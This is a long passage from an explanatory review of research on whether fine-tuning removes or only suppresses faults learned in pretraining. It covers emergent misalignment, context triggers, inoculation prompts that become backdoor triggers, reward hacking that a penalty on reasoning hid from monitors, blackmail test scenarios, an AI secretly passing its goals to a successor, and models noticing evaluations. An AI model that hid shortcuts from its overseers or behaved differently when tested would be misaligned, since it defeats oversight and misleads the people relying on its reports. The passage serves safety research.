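Those models were learning artificial tasks. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a real inherited failure, the tendency of GPT-2 to continue some prompts with insults and obscenities. They used the medium-sized version, which has 24 layers. In each layer, 4,096 neurons add something to the network's internal state $x$:

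$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which determines when it is active, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the state when active. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero when $x$ points away from the key. A neuron whose value makes swear words more probable therefore has little effect unless $x$ points towards its key.

Lee and colleagues found such neurons by training a classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal state, then looking for values that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. One value promoted obscenities, and another promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting the first value from the last layer's state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these values contribute to toxic text.

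The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. Yet the model's weights barely changed, including the toxic neurons' keys and values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted $x$ away from the toxic keys, so those neurons were less active.

To undo the training, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before the change. The close match with the original 0.453 depends on the choice of multiplier, and the same edit might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. But the edit could hardly have worked if DPO had removed what the seven neurons do.

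Lee and colleagues found changes spread throughout the network, whereas Jain and colleagues found a few decisive neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because they trained with DPO, which penalises drift from the original model, while Jain and colleagues fine-tuned without such a penalty. Many small changes can keep that penalty low while still favouring the preferred continuations.

The survival of the toxic neurons matters because the model could still produce insults on the same prompts after a small change. It isn't a fault in itself, since a model that helps moderate a forum has to represent insults.

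### When training changes more than the surface

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in larger models, including OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights. It compared the base and fine-tuned versions layer by layer, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two networks organise inputs the same way. Similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 in the final layer. The attention weights also changed most in the top layers.

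This fits the idea of a wrapper, but an average over many inputs can't show whether a particular fault survived. Lee and colleagues' model became much less toxic with almost no change in its weights, so small changes can have large effects. Changing the middle layers can also help more than ordinary fine-tuning suggests. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained only those layers, accuracy on grade-school maths problems reached 37.5%, compared with 28% when they trained all layers. They didn't test whether this removes faults more thoroughly.

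Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning did alter the original computation in some cases. One Tracr model, fine-tuned with small update steps to count b's, still attended to the a's. Its attention changed when the steps were larger and the data had no fixed relation between the two letters. Fine-tuning seems most likely to leave an old mechanism unchanged when the steps are small and the mechanism still helps with the new task.

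Long training can change a mechanism too. In the smallest Pythia model, the heads that copied the wrong name eventually became helpful. That took tens of thousands of steps on varied text, far more than the fine-tuning in these experiments used. Companies now post-train for much longer than these experiments did, so results from short runs may overstate how much of the original mechanism survives in their models.

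However, using more computation in post-training doesn't necessarily change a model's tendencies more. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team was surprised by this and doesn't claim that it holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

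### Do models tend to revert to pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to pull a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency it calls "elasticity". It treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since better prediction allows shorter codes. A model has limited capacity, so when new data disturbs it, it should lose more of its fit to small datasets, such as those used for fine-tuning, than to large ones, such as the pretraining data.

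They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiffer spring less, and here the size of a dataset plays the role of stiffness. Let $P_\theta$ be the model's distribution, $D_1$ the pretraining data and $D_2$ the alignment data, which teaches the model to behave as its developers want. The claim is that a small disturbance changes the model's distance from each dataset so that, up to a constant factor,

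$$|D_1|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_1}) \approx |D_2|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_2})$$

The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. If the formula applied to it exactly, a disturbance that increased its distance from the pretraining data by 0.001 would increase its distance from the post-training data by about 0.13.

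Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. The difference ranged from 0.2268 against 0.3229 to 0.1719 against 0.1721.

In another experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost that safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. Safety also initially fell faster in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

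These experiments show that alignment training is easy to undo, but they are weaker evidence that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour. Training on unsafe answers teaches a model to be unsafe, so it may be learning from the new data rather than reverting. A model trained on 10,000 safe answers has also learned more about the format and the difference between safe and unsafe answers, which could help it learn the opposite behaviour. A useful control would be to train the base model on the same unsafe answers and see whether it ends up behaving the same way.

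The theory is also incomplete because it ignores the order of training, treating all the data as if the model compressed them together. In practice a model usually adapts most to the data it saw last, which is why fine-tuning works. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and that they haven't tested elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

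Later work suggests that the content of the training data matters as well as the amount. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. According to the paper, the examples that most strongly trigger reversion are those whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would predict. If so, a developer could reduce the damage by leaving out a few examples, without having to match the size of the pretraining data.

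### Emergent misalignment and the persona feature

Small amounts of training can also change behaviour far beyond the training topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When it was asked for ten quick ways to get money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

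OpenAI looked for the cause among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network's activity. The researchers fitted the autoencoder to the base model underlying GPT-4o because they hypothesised that the important features had formed in pretraining. One feature, which they called the "misaligned persona" feature, became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary web text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

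Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models almost eliminated such answers in models trained on insecure code, but reduced them less in models trained on bad legal information. The feature therefore helps cause the behaviour, though other features are probably involved.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, suggested in a 2026 interview with Qureshi that it happens because fine-tuning on insecure code changes the character the model plays. Pretraining text contains few characters who are malicious about Python code but kind and honest about everything else. Generally malicious characters are much more common.

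Some made-up numbers show how this might work. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the model gives a one in 10,000 chance that its character is generally malicious and a one in a million chance that it is malicious only about code. Both characters would be equally likely to write the insecure code, so the examples raise both probabilities by the same factor, and general malice remains 100 times as likely. Evans stresses that this isn't a full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

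The autoencoder found the persona feature in the base model, which is good evidence that the feature existed before fine-tuning. But an autoencoder fitted to the base model can describe changes only in terms of what that model already had, so it would tend to miss anything that fine-tuning created. The autoencoder also doesn't show which pretraining text the feature came from. Fiction, history and text about AI are obvious candidates.

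OpenAI fine-tuned the model that had learned to write insecure code on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0% after only 30 steps, or 120 examples. This fits poorly with the idea that models revert specifically to pretraining, since the model quickly returned to behaviour it had acquired in post-training. It may be more accurate to say that a little training can switch a model between characters it already has.

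On this account, the repair makes the malicious character less likely to appear but doesn't delete it. OpenAI says correct answers "suppress" the feature. The feature also remains in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI tuned for ChatGPT. It is most active there when users try to get around the safety training by asking the model to play an abnormal character.

### Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

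A score of 0% means less if the misalignment depends on how a question is asked. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction didn't ask for anything harmful. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

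| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Ordinary questions | With the coding template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A tester who used the template on the first GPT-4o model would have about a 92% chance of seeing a misaligned answer within ten tries, while one who asked only ordinary questions might conclude that the harmless data had solved the problem.

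The training loss may explain why mixing fails in this way. The model gets the lowest loss by writing insecure code for coding tasks and giving helpful answers in conversation. Harmless conversations therefore teach it not to misbehave in conversation, but do little to change the code it writes.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on normal recipes mixed with recipes for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, which made up 20% of the total. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make money quickly, but it did so 4.3% of the time when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The rate was 0% when a user was bored on a road trip and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model was as accurate as before on TruthfulQA, so that test wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

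Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. In the run with 10,000 harmless conversations, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the template, mostly to two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none under the template, so the later training hadn't fully restored the original behaviour. As Evans points out, even one failure in a thousand could harm many people if a billion use a model every month.

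OpenAI repaired its model with only 120 examples of secure code, but tested the result with general questions. Because secure code resembles the insecure code that caused the misalignment, training on it might also remove the misalignment in coding contexts, where training on harmless conversations is less likely to remove it. A simple test would be to try the coding template on a model repaired with secure code.

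### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a fault from spreading. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. For example, a model trained on insecure code should be less likely to become malicious in general if its training instructions say that it is malicious, because the instructions already account for the insecure code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in reinforcement learning for its production models.

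The researchers' own tests show that an instruction added during training can become a trigger for the behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless biographical answers that together fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. When a question used the same answer format as those 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting model called itself Hitler nearly every time the instruction was present, but in nine of ten runs it almost never did so when the instruction was absent.

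Similar wording could also trigger the behaviour, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between runs, and with a different inoculation instruction a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so the extent of the problem is hard to predict.

The method works better when a model trains on answers it wrote itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give such answers. When another model had written the answers, repeating the instruction at test time produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any visible effect. But training on its own answers didn't reliably help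 Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Inoculation can still be worth using, because a fault that appears only after an unusual instruction will harm fewer people than one that appears everywhere. But developers may wrongly take a clean test result to mean that the fault is gone. Behaviours that researchers planted during training have also survived later safety training.

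### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training can also remove the signs of a fault while the fault gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

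*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have found fewer shortcuts, even though the model was taking more.

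In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but not that it made them more common, since models often learn more shortcuts during reinforcement learning anyway. The shortcuts probably came mostly from that training rather than pretraining. But training could also hide an inherited fault without removing it whenever the reward depends on how an answer looks. A model that learns not to write "people like me don't trust foreigners" may still make decisions consistent with that statement.

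### Applying the four tests

The table applies the four tests of removal to the main experiments. A dash means that the results described here don't settle the matter.

| Behaviour | Usual test | Unusual inputs | Brief further training | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot twists, after randomisation (Jain and colleagues) | Passed | – | Failed, compared with a model that never learned them | Failed: a classifier could still detect twists |
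| Toxic text in GPT-2 (Lee and colleagues) | Partly passed | – | –, but a small edit to the weights brought it back | Failed |
| Unsafe answers (Ji and colleagues) | Improved | – | Failed, though the training taught unsafe answers | – |
| Misalignment repaired with secure code (OpenAI) | Passed | – | – | Probably failed: the persona feature is suppressed |
| Misalignment from insecure code, with harmless data mixed in (Dubiński and colleagues) | Nearly passed | Failed | – | – |
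| The same fault, with harmless data afterwards (Dubiński and colleagues) | Nearly passed | Failed, but rarely | – | – |
| Shortcuts (Google) | Passed only if the test looks for admissions | – | – | – |

None of these experiments shows a clear pass on any of the three stricter tests. Removal may still be possible, because most of the researchers were looking for faults that survive, and an experiment in which a fault simply disappears attracts less attention. The dashes also matter, because these results don't show whether the model that OpenAI repaired would stay repaired after a company fine-tuned it for customer service.

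The failures also differ in how much they would worry a developer. Jain and colleagues brought twists back by training on twists, but a company is unlikely to train a model on a dangerous behaviour by accident. Lee and colleagues had to know which seven neurons to change. But a user could trigger the misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models just by mentioning the sea or asking for a particular format.

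### From planted faults to inherited ones

Lee and colleagues studied a fault that came from pretraining, but researchers planted most of the other faults by fine-tuning. Planted faults are convenient because researchers know their origin and can compare the model with a version that never had them. But they may be unusual in ways that affect how easy they are to find or remove.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, behave badly or have other peculiarities. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and compared their activations on only the first five tokens. The differences often revealed what the fine-tuning had been about, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts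 about baking, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe.

With access to the traces, another language model identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as a version that could only chat with the fine-tuned models. Minder and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfit because their training examples all had something in common. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

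A fault from pretraining is unlikely to leave such an obvious trace, since it develops gradually from a huge variety of text. It may also depend on features that the model needs for other things, as the toxic neurons in GPT-2 probably do. So it would be risky to conclude from OpenAI's quick repair that 120 examples could fix an inherited prejudice. The planted faults came from only a short training run, and GPT-4o could still return to its earlier good behaviour. A model with an inherited fault may have no earlier good behaviour to return to.

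Faults inherited from pretraining probably depend on context too. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting differently in different kinds of documents, just as Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures rewarded models for treating code and conversation differently. An inherited fault may therefore survive in contexts that resemble its source and that post-training rarely covers.

Preference learning seems to have suppressed rather than removed the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to have this prejudice. After preference learning, they still showed it when judging speakers of African American English, but much less when the researchers asked openly about race.

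A developer who wants to know whether training has removed an inherited fault should therefore test the model in the kinds of text where people make the same mistake. If a model learned in pretraining to say that the pen costs 10 cents, and later training removed that fault, it should get the puzzle right both when a student asks for help and when the question comes up halfway through a page of careless forum posts.

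## Correcting failures during pretraining instead

If later training often leaves an inherited fault in place, developers could change the pretraining text to try to stop the model from learning it. Suppose the notebook puzzle appears 1,000 times in that text, 700 of them with the wrong answer, and a program can find 90% of those wrong answers. The developer has four main options.

| Method | What the developer does |
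|---|---|
| Filtering | Deletes the 630 wrong answers that the program found |
| Rewriting | Has a language model turn each of them into a text that explains the mistake |
| Labelling | Keeps them but marks them as bad, then asks the finished model for text marked as good |
| Adding synthetic documents | Leaves them alone and adds new texts with the right answer |

After filtering, 70 of the 370 remaining answers are wrong, so the best possible predictor would output "20 cents" 19% of the time instead of 70%. Labelling gives the same 19% when the model continues text marked as good. Reaching 19% by adding documents alone would take 2,700 new ones. All four methods require someone to know the right answer before training starts.

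### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering, labelling and three other ways of using quality scores in pretraining. They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, and targeted offensive language, leaked personal information and badly formatted Python code. A program scored every sentence or line of code. For labelling, they put a marker $c^i$, meaning good or bad, before each segment $x^i$ and kept the usual loss:

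$$-\log P_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

They then prompted the model with the "good" marker. The text it generated had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Labelling mostly avoided this because the model could still learn from the bad text.

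Korbak and colleagues also tried labelling late, switching an ordinary model to labelled text for the last half or the last tenth of its training. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The models labelled throughout also saw two to ten times as much labelled text, so these scores don't show that early labels are better than late ones. The researchers link the result to the amount of feedback.

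Labelling also suppresses a fault rather than removing it. The model learns to write insults after the "bad" marker, and anyone who controls the prompt can supply that marker. Even without the marker, an automated attacker kept finding prompts that made the models behave worse, with no clear limit after ten rounds.

### Why deleting harmful text can backfire

Filtering pretraining data comes closer to removal, at least for knowledge. The model in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) never learned much hazardous biology because its developers filtered that material out of the pretraining data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning this model on school maths problems hardly changed its score on hazardous biology questions, from 24.6% to 25.2%. The same training raised the score of a different model, which had learned the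 biology and then gone through unlearning, from 28.1% to 36.3%. The filtered model had little of this knowledge to recover, though it could presumably still use hazardous facts supplied in a prompt.

Filtering works less well for behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of it. They then gave the models the same kind of safety fine-tuning, trained them briefly on school maths, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

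| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse requests based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags that mark unsafe text | 8.4% |

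In one rewritten example, the caption on a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The tags also let a search procedure discard, at each step, the half of the candidate continuations that the model most strongly associates with unsafe text. Some of the last improvement may therefore come from how the model generates answers rather than from what it learned.

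When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the maths training, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text. Before the maths training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the usual test would not have shown this difference.

The model pretrained only on safe text probably did badly because it had never learned to recognise what it should refuse. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that such models were also the least safe before any fine-tuning. When the rewritten text, refusals and tags came earlier in pretraining, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly. So for this kind of fault, a developer should want the model to keep some trace of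 harmful material.

The best time to start adding the other material depended on how the model was used. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when they trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. With the tag-based search, it was better to include the other material from the beginning.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues studied a different inherited failure. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from it that this is how an AI behaves. If so, documents about well-behaved AI might correct that expectation.

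The researchers wrote 4,174 test questions, each offering an AI one acceptable and one harmful action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote thousands of documents, including news reports, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

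The researchers then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on four versions of the data. The added documents made up about 1% of the text. All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference learning. The last column gives results with a prompt that calls the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
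|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, much larger than that of filtering, and it carried over to the unmatched questions and persisted after post-training. But a model that guesses will choose the harmful action 50% of the time, so the ordinary base model's 45% shows little preference either way and is weak evidence that web text had taught that model to misbehave.

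The similarity between the documents and the test may explain much of the improvement. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, but it worked far less well. OLMo 2 7B, which had no special documents, made the harmful choice only 8% of the time with the same prompt. Its pretraining and post-training data also differed, so the comparison can't isolate a cause, but it shows that a model can score low without the special documents.

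The result for the misaligned documents is hard to reconcile with the theory. Training on them made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it did better than the ordinary model, at 21% compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, so post-training can target it more easily. This would fit the failure of safe-only text in the experiments by Maini and colleagues.

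However, the same kind of documents did harm when models saw them only late in training. Models that saw them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens afterwards, chose the harmful action 42% and 43% of the time after post-training. If exposure makes a fault easier to correct, it apparently has to happen early. The results could also be due to chance, since the researchers ran each condition only once.

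The researchers also tested whether the improvement lasted. Training on another 730 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions didn't return the models to their pretrained behaviour, contrary to what Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity would suggest. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and the aligned documents didn't consistently protect them.

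### A test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. The team trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy was trained on neither set.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
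|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and preference learning, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
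| Tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks |

On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences and much better scores overall. The differences were smaller still on the unmatched questions.

In the chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The exceptions were a scenario that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, where the aligned copy did better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the misaligned copy did better. On agent tasks, such as programming problems that can be solved only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Although it included no safety training, it improved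 the scores on every chat test except blackmail.

The two studies agree where their tests overlap, so they mainly disagree about how far the effect extends. Tice and colleagues didn't test chats or agent tasks, and their models might have shown no benefit there either. They also didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. That training may overwrite the effect or teach the model to think through the choice.

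OpenAI also left safety training out of its test to isolate the effect of the documents. But early text might work mainly by helping a model learn or keep the safety it is taught later, which the test couldn't have detected. OpenAI also suggests that any documents on the subject, good or bad, may make the model more alert to alignment, or better at noticing that it is being tested. Noticing tests would improve its scores without making it safer.

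### The last text before fine-tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found evidence that the text a model is trained on before safety training can affect how long the effects of safety training last. They made six copies of a model with 1 billion weights that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics, or harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They then fine-tuned all six copies identically to refuse harmful requests.

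After fine-tuning, the web copy and the safety copy were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions, so an ordinary test at that stage wouldn't have predicted how differently further training would affect them. Preference learning aimed at helpfulness then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, which has nothing to do with safety, lowered the web copy's rate by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1, even though both copies learned the task equally well.

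Two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points in preference learning, while the copy trained on it first lost about 36. Essays and guidelines on how an AI should behave gave no consistent protection, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so its protection was partly indiscriminate. A classifier that scored the harm in the answers found at most a weak difference between the safety copy and the web copy.

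The effect also shrank as the same 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. The safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the researchers started from the model at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion, where the safety text was 0.0125% of what came before. This could help explain the OpenAI result. If the o4-mini-sized model had been trained on, for illustration, 10 trillion tokens, 340 million would be 0.003% of that. But the documents did change its answers to the two-option questions, so there was enough text to have some effect.

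### Copying safety from one model to another

Shang and colleagues tried to get the durability of safety pretraining without repeating it for every model. They used the 1.7-billion-weight model from *Safety Pretraining* as a teacher for SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the student writes, as in the training of DeepSeek-V4. The prompts come from the safety data, and ordinary instruction data help preserve the student's other skills. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after brief training on school maths.

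| Model | Before maths training | After maths training | Average score on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety fine-tuning | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 trained on text the teacher wrote | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 corrected by the teacher on its own text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

The method in the last row is a form of post-training, so a model can acquire fairly durable safety after an ordinary pretraining run. A student trained to imitate the teacher's text looked just as safe before the maths training, but its safety did not last, probably because imitation never corrected the student in the situations where the student itself would go wrong.

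The students kept only some of the teacher's durability. For Llama 3 8B, a larger student from another family, harmful requests succeeded 11.9% of the time after maths training, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. In a separate test, the smaller student lost its advantage when at least a fifth of the new training examples were harmful, while the teacher stayed much safer.

Shang and colleagues attribute the teacher's low ability scores to safety pretraining, but their comparison with SmolLM2 is unfair because SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens and the teacher on about 600 billion. Maini and colleagues compared their models with ones pretrained on raw web text and found similar scores on standard benchmarks.

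### What early and late correction cost

Tice and colleagues estimate that one complete training run costs about $35,000. The table's cost estimates for each attempt at a correction assume that this amount is spread evenly over the tokens and that the developer could reuse all earlier training. Post-training would add a few hundred dollars.

| When the aligned documents are added | Tokens to train on | Rough cost of an attempt | Harmful choices after post-training |
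|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | $35,000 | 9% |
| In midtraining only | 50 billion | $3,200 | 14% |
| In an extra billion tokens at the end | 1 billion | $60 | 9% |

On this test, the cheapest option did as well as the most expensive one. A developer who needed ten attempts to get the documents right would spend about $600 instead of $350,000, and would learn the result of each attempt much sooner. Pretraining costs far more for the largest commercial models, so correcting failures at that stage could mean waiting for the next model. Commercial models can generate the synthetic text for only around $500 per billion tokens.

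Changing the text can also make a model less capable. The models trained with aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven benchmarks, though with one run each this could partly be noise. Filtering discards useful text along with the bad. The filter for writing about AI had to catch all 230 known examples of text about hostile machines, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. One flagged document was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

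A more serious limit is that developers can correct faults early only if they expect them. They can look for insults or dangerous recipes, but nobody knows which passages teach a model the framing effect, and a classifier trained on people's judgements will miss the errors those people share. Late correction can start when a user reports a problem. Early correction could still help with unforeseen faults if it changed a model's general tendencies. The improvement on unmatched questions gives some hope that it can, but the same models' response to bad advice and OpenAI's chat and agent tests give much less hope.

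These experiments also mostly concern harmful requests and the behaviour of AI characters, so they don't show whether rewriting a popular myth in the pretraining text would correct it more durably than fine-tuning. There is a separate case for teaching missing skills early. Allen-Zhu, for example, advises including reasoning examples from early in pretraining.

### Where midtraining ends and fine-tuning begins

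Training on the last billion tokens worked, but the model had already finished pretraining and midtraining by then, so it is hard to say whether this is a correction during pretraining. OpenAI describes its own midtraining step as fine-tuning the model on documents.

None of the usual distinctions between fine-tuning and earlier training is sharp. The fine-tuning by Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens, eight times as many as the late synthetic documents, although fine-tuning is usually the smaller stage. It also counted the loss on the users' messages, whereas fine-tuning usually counts it only on the responses. Its largest step size was about a third of the one in midtraining, which is a difference of degree. Format doesn't separate the stages either, because *Safety Pretraining* put dialogues with refusals into the pretraining text, and Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions.

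Tice and colleagues use "pretraining data" for all unstructured text that comes before post-training. This is reasonable, but it groups together changes to the data that differ enormously in cost and in how much of the model's training they affect. The term also covers text added late in this period, and correcting a fault with such text can't show that the fault has to be corrected early.

It may matter more that documents describe how an AI behaves and why, while fine-tuning examples only demonstrate the behavior. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a base model on 500 million tokens of documents and another on the same content written as dialogues, with the same step size and later training. None of these studies made that comparison.

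## What fast improvement shows about underlying failures

Developers may not need to change the pretraining text if post-training keeps improving at its present speed. The case for expecting this is an argument from progress:

1. Current models no longer show many failures that critics once called deep.
2. Better prompting and post-training did much of the work.
3. So better prompting and post-training will deal with the remaining failures too.

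The conclusion extends a trend, so its strength depends on how closely the failures that have gone resemble the ones that remain.

### Failures that have disappeared

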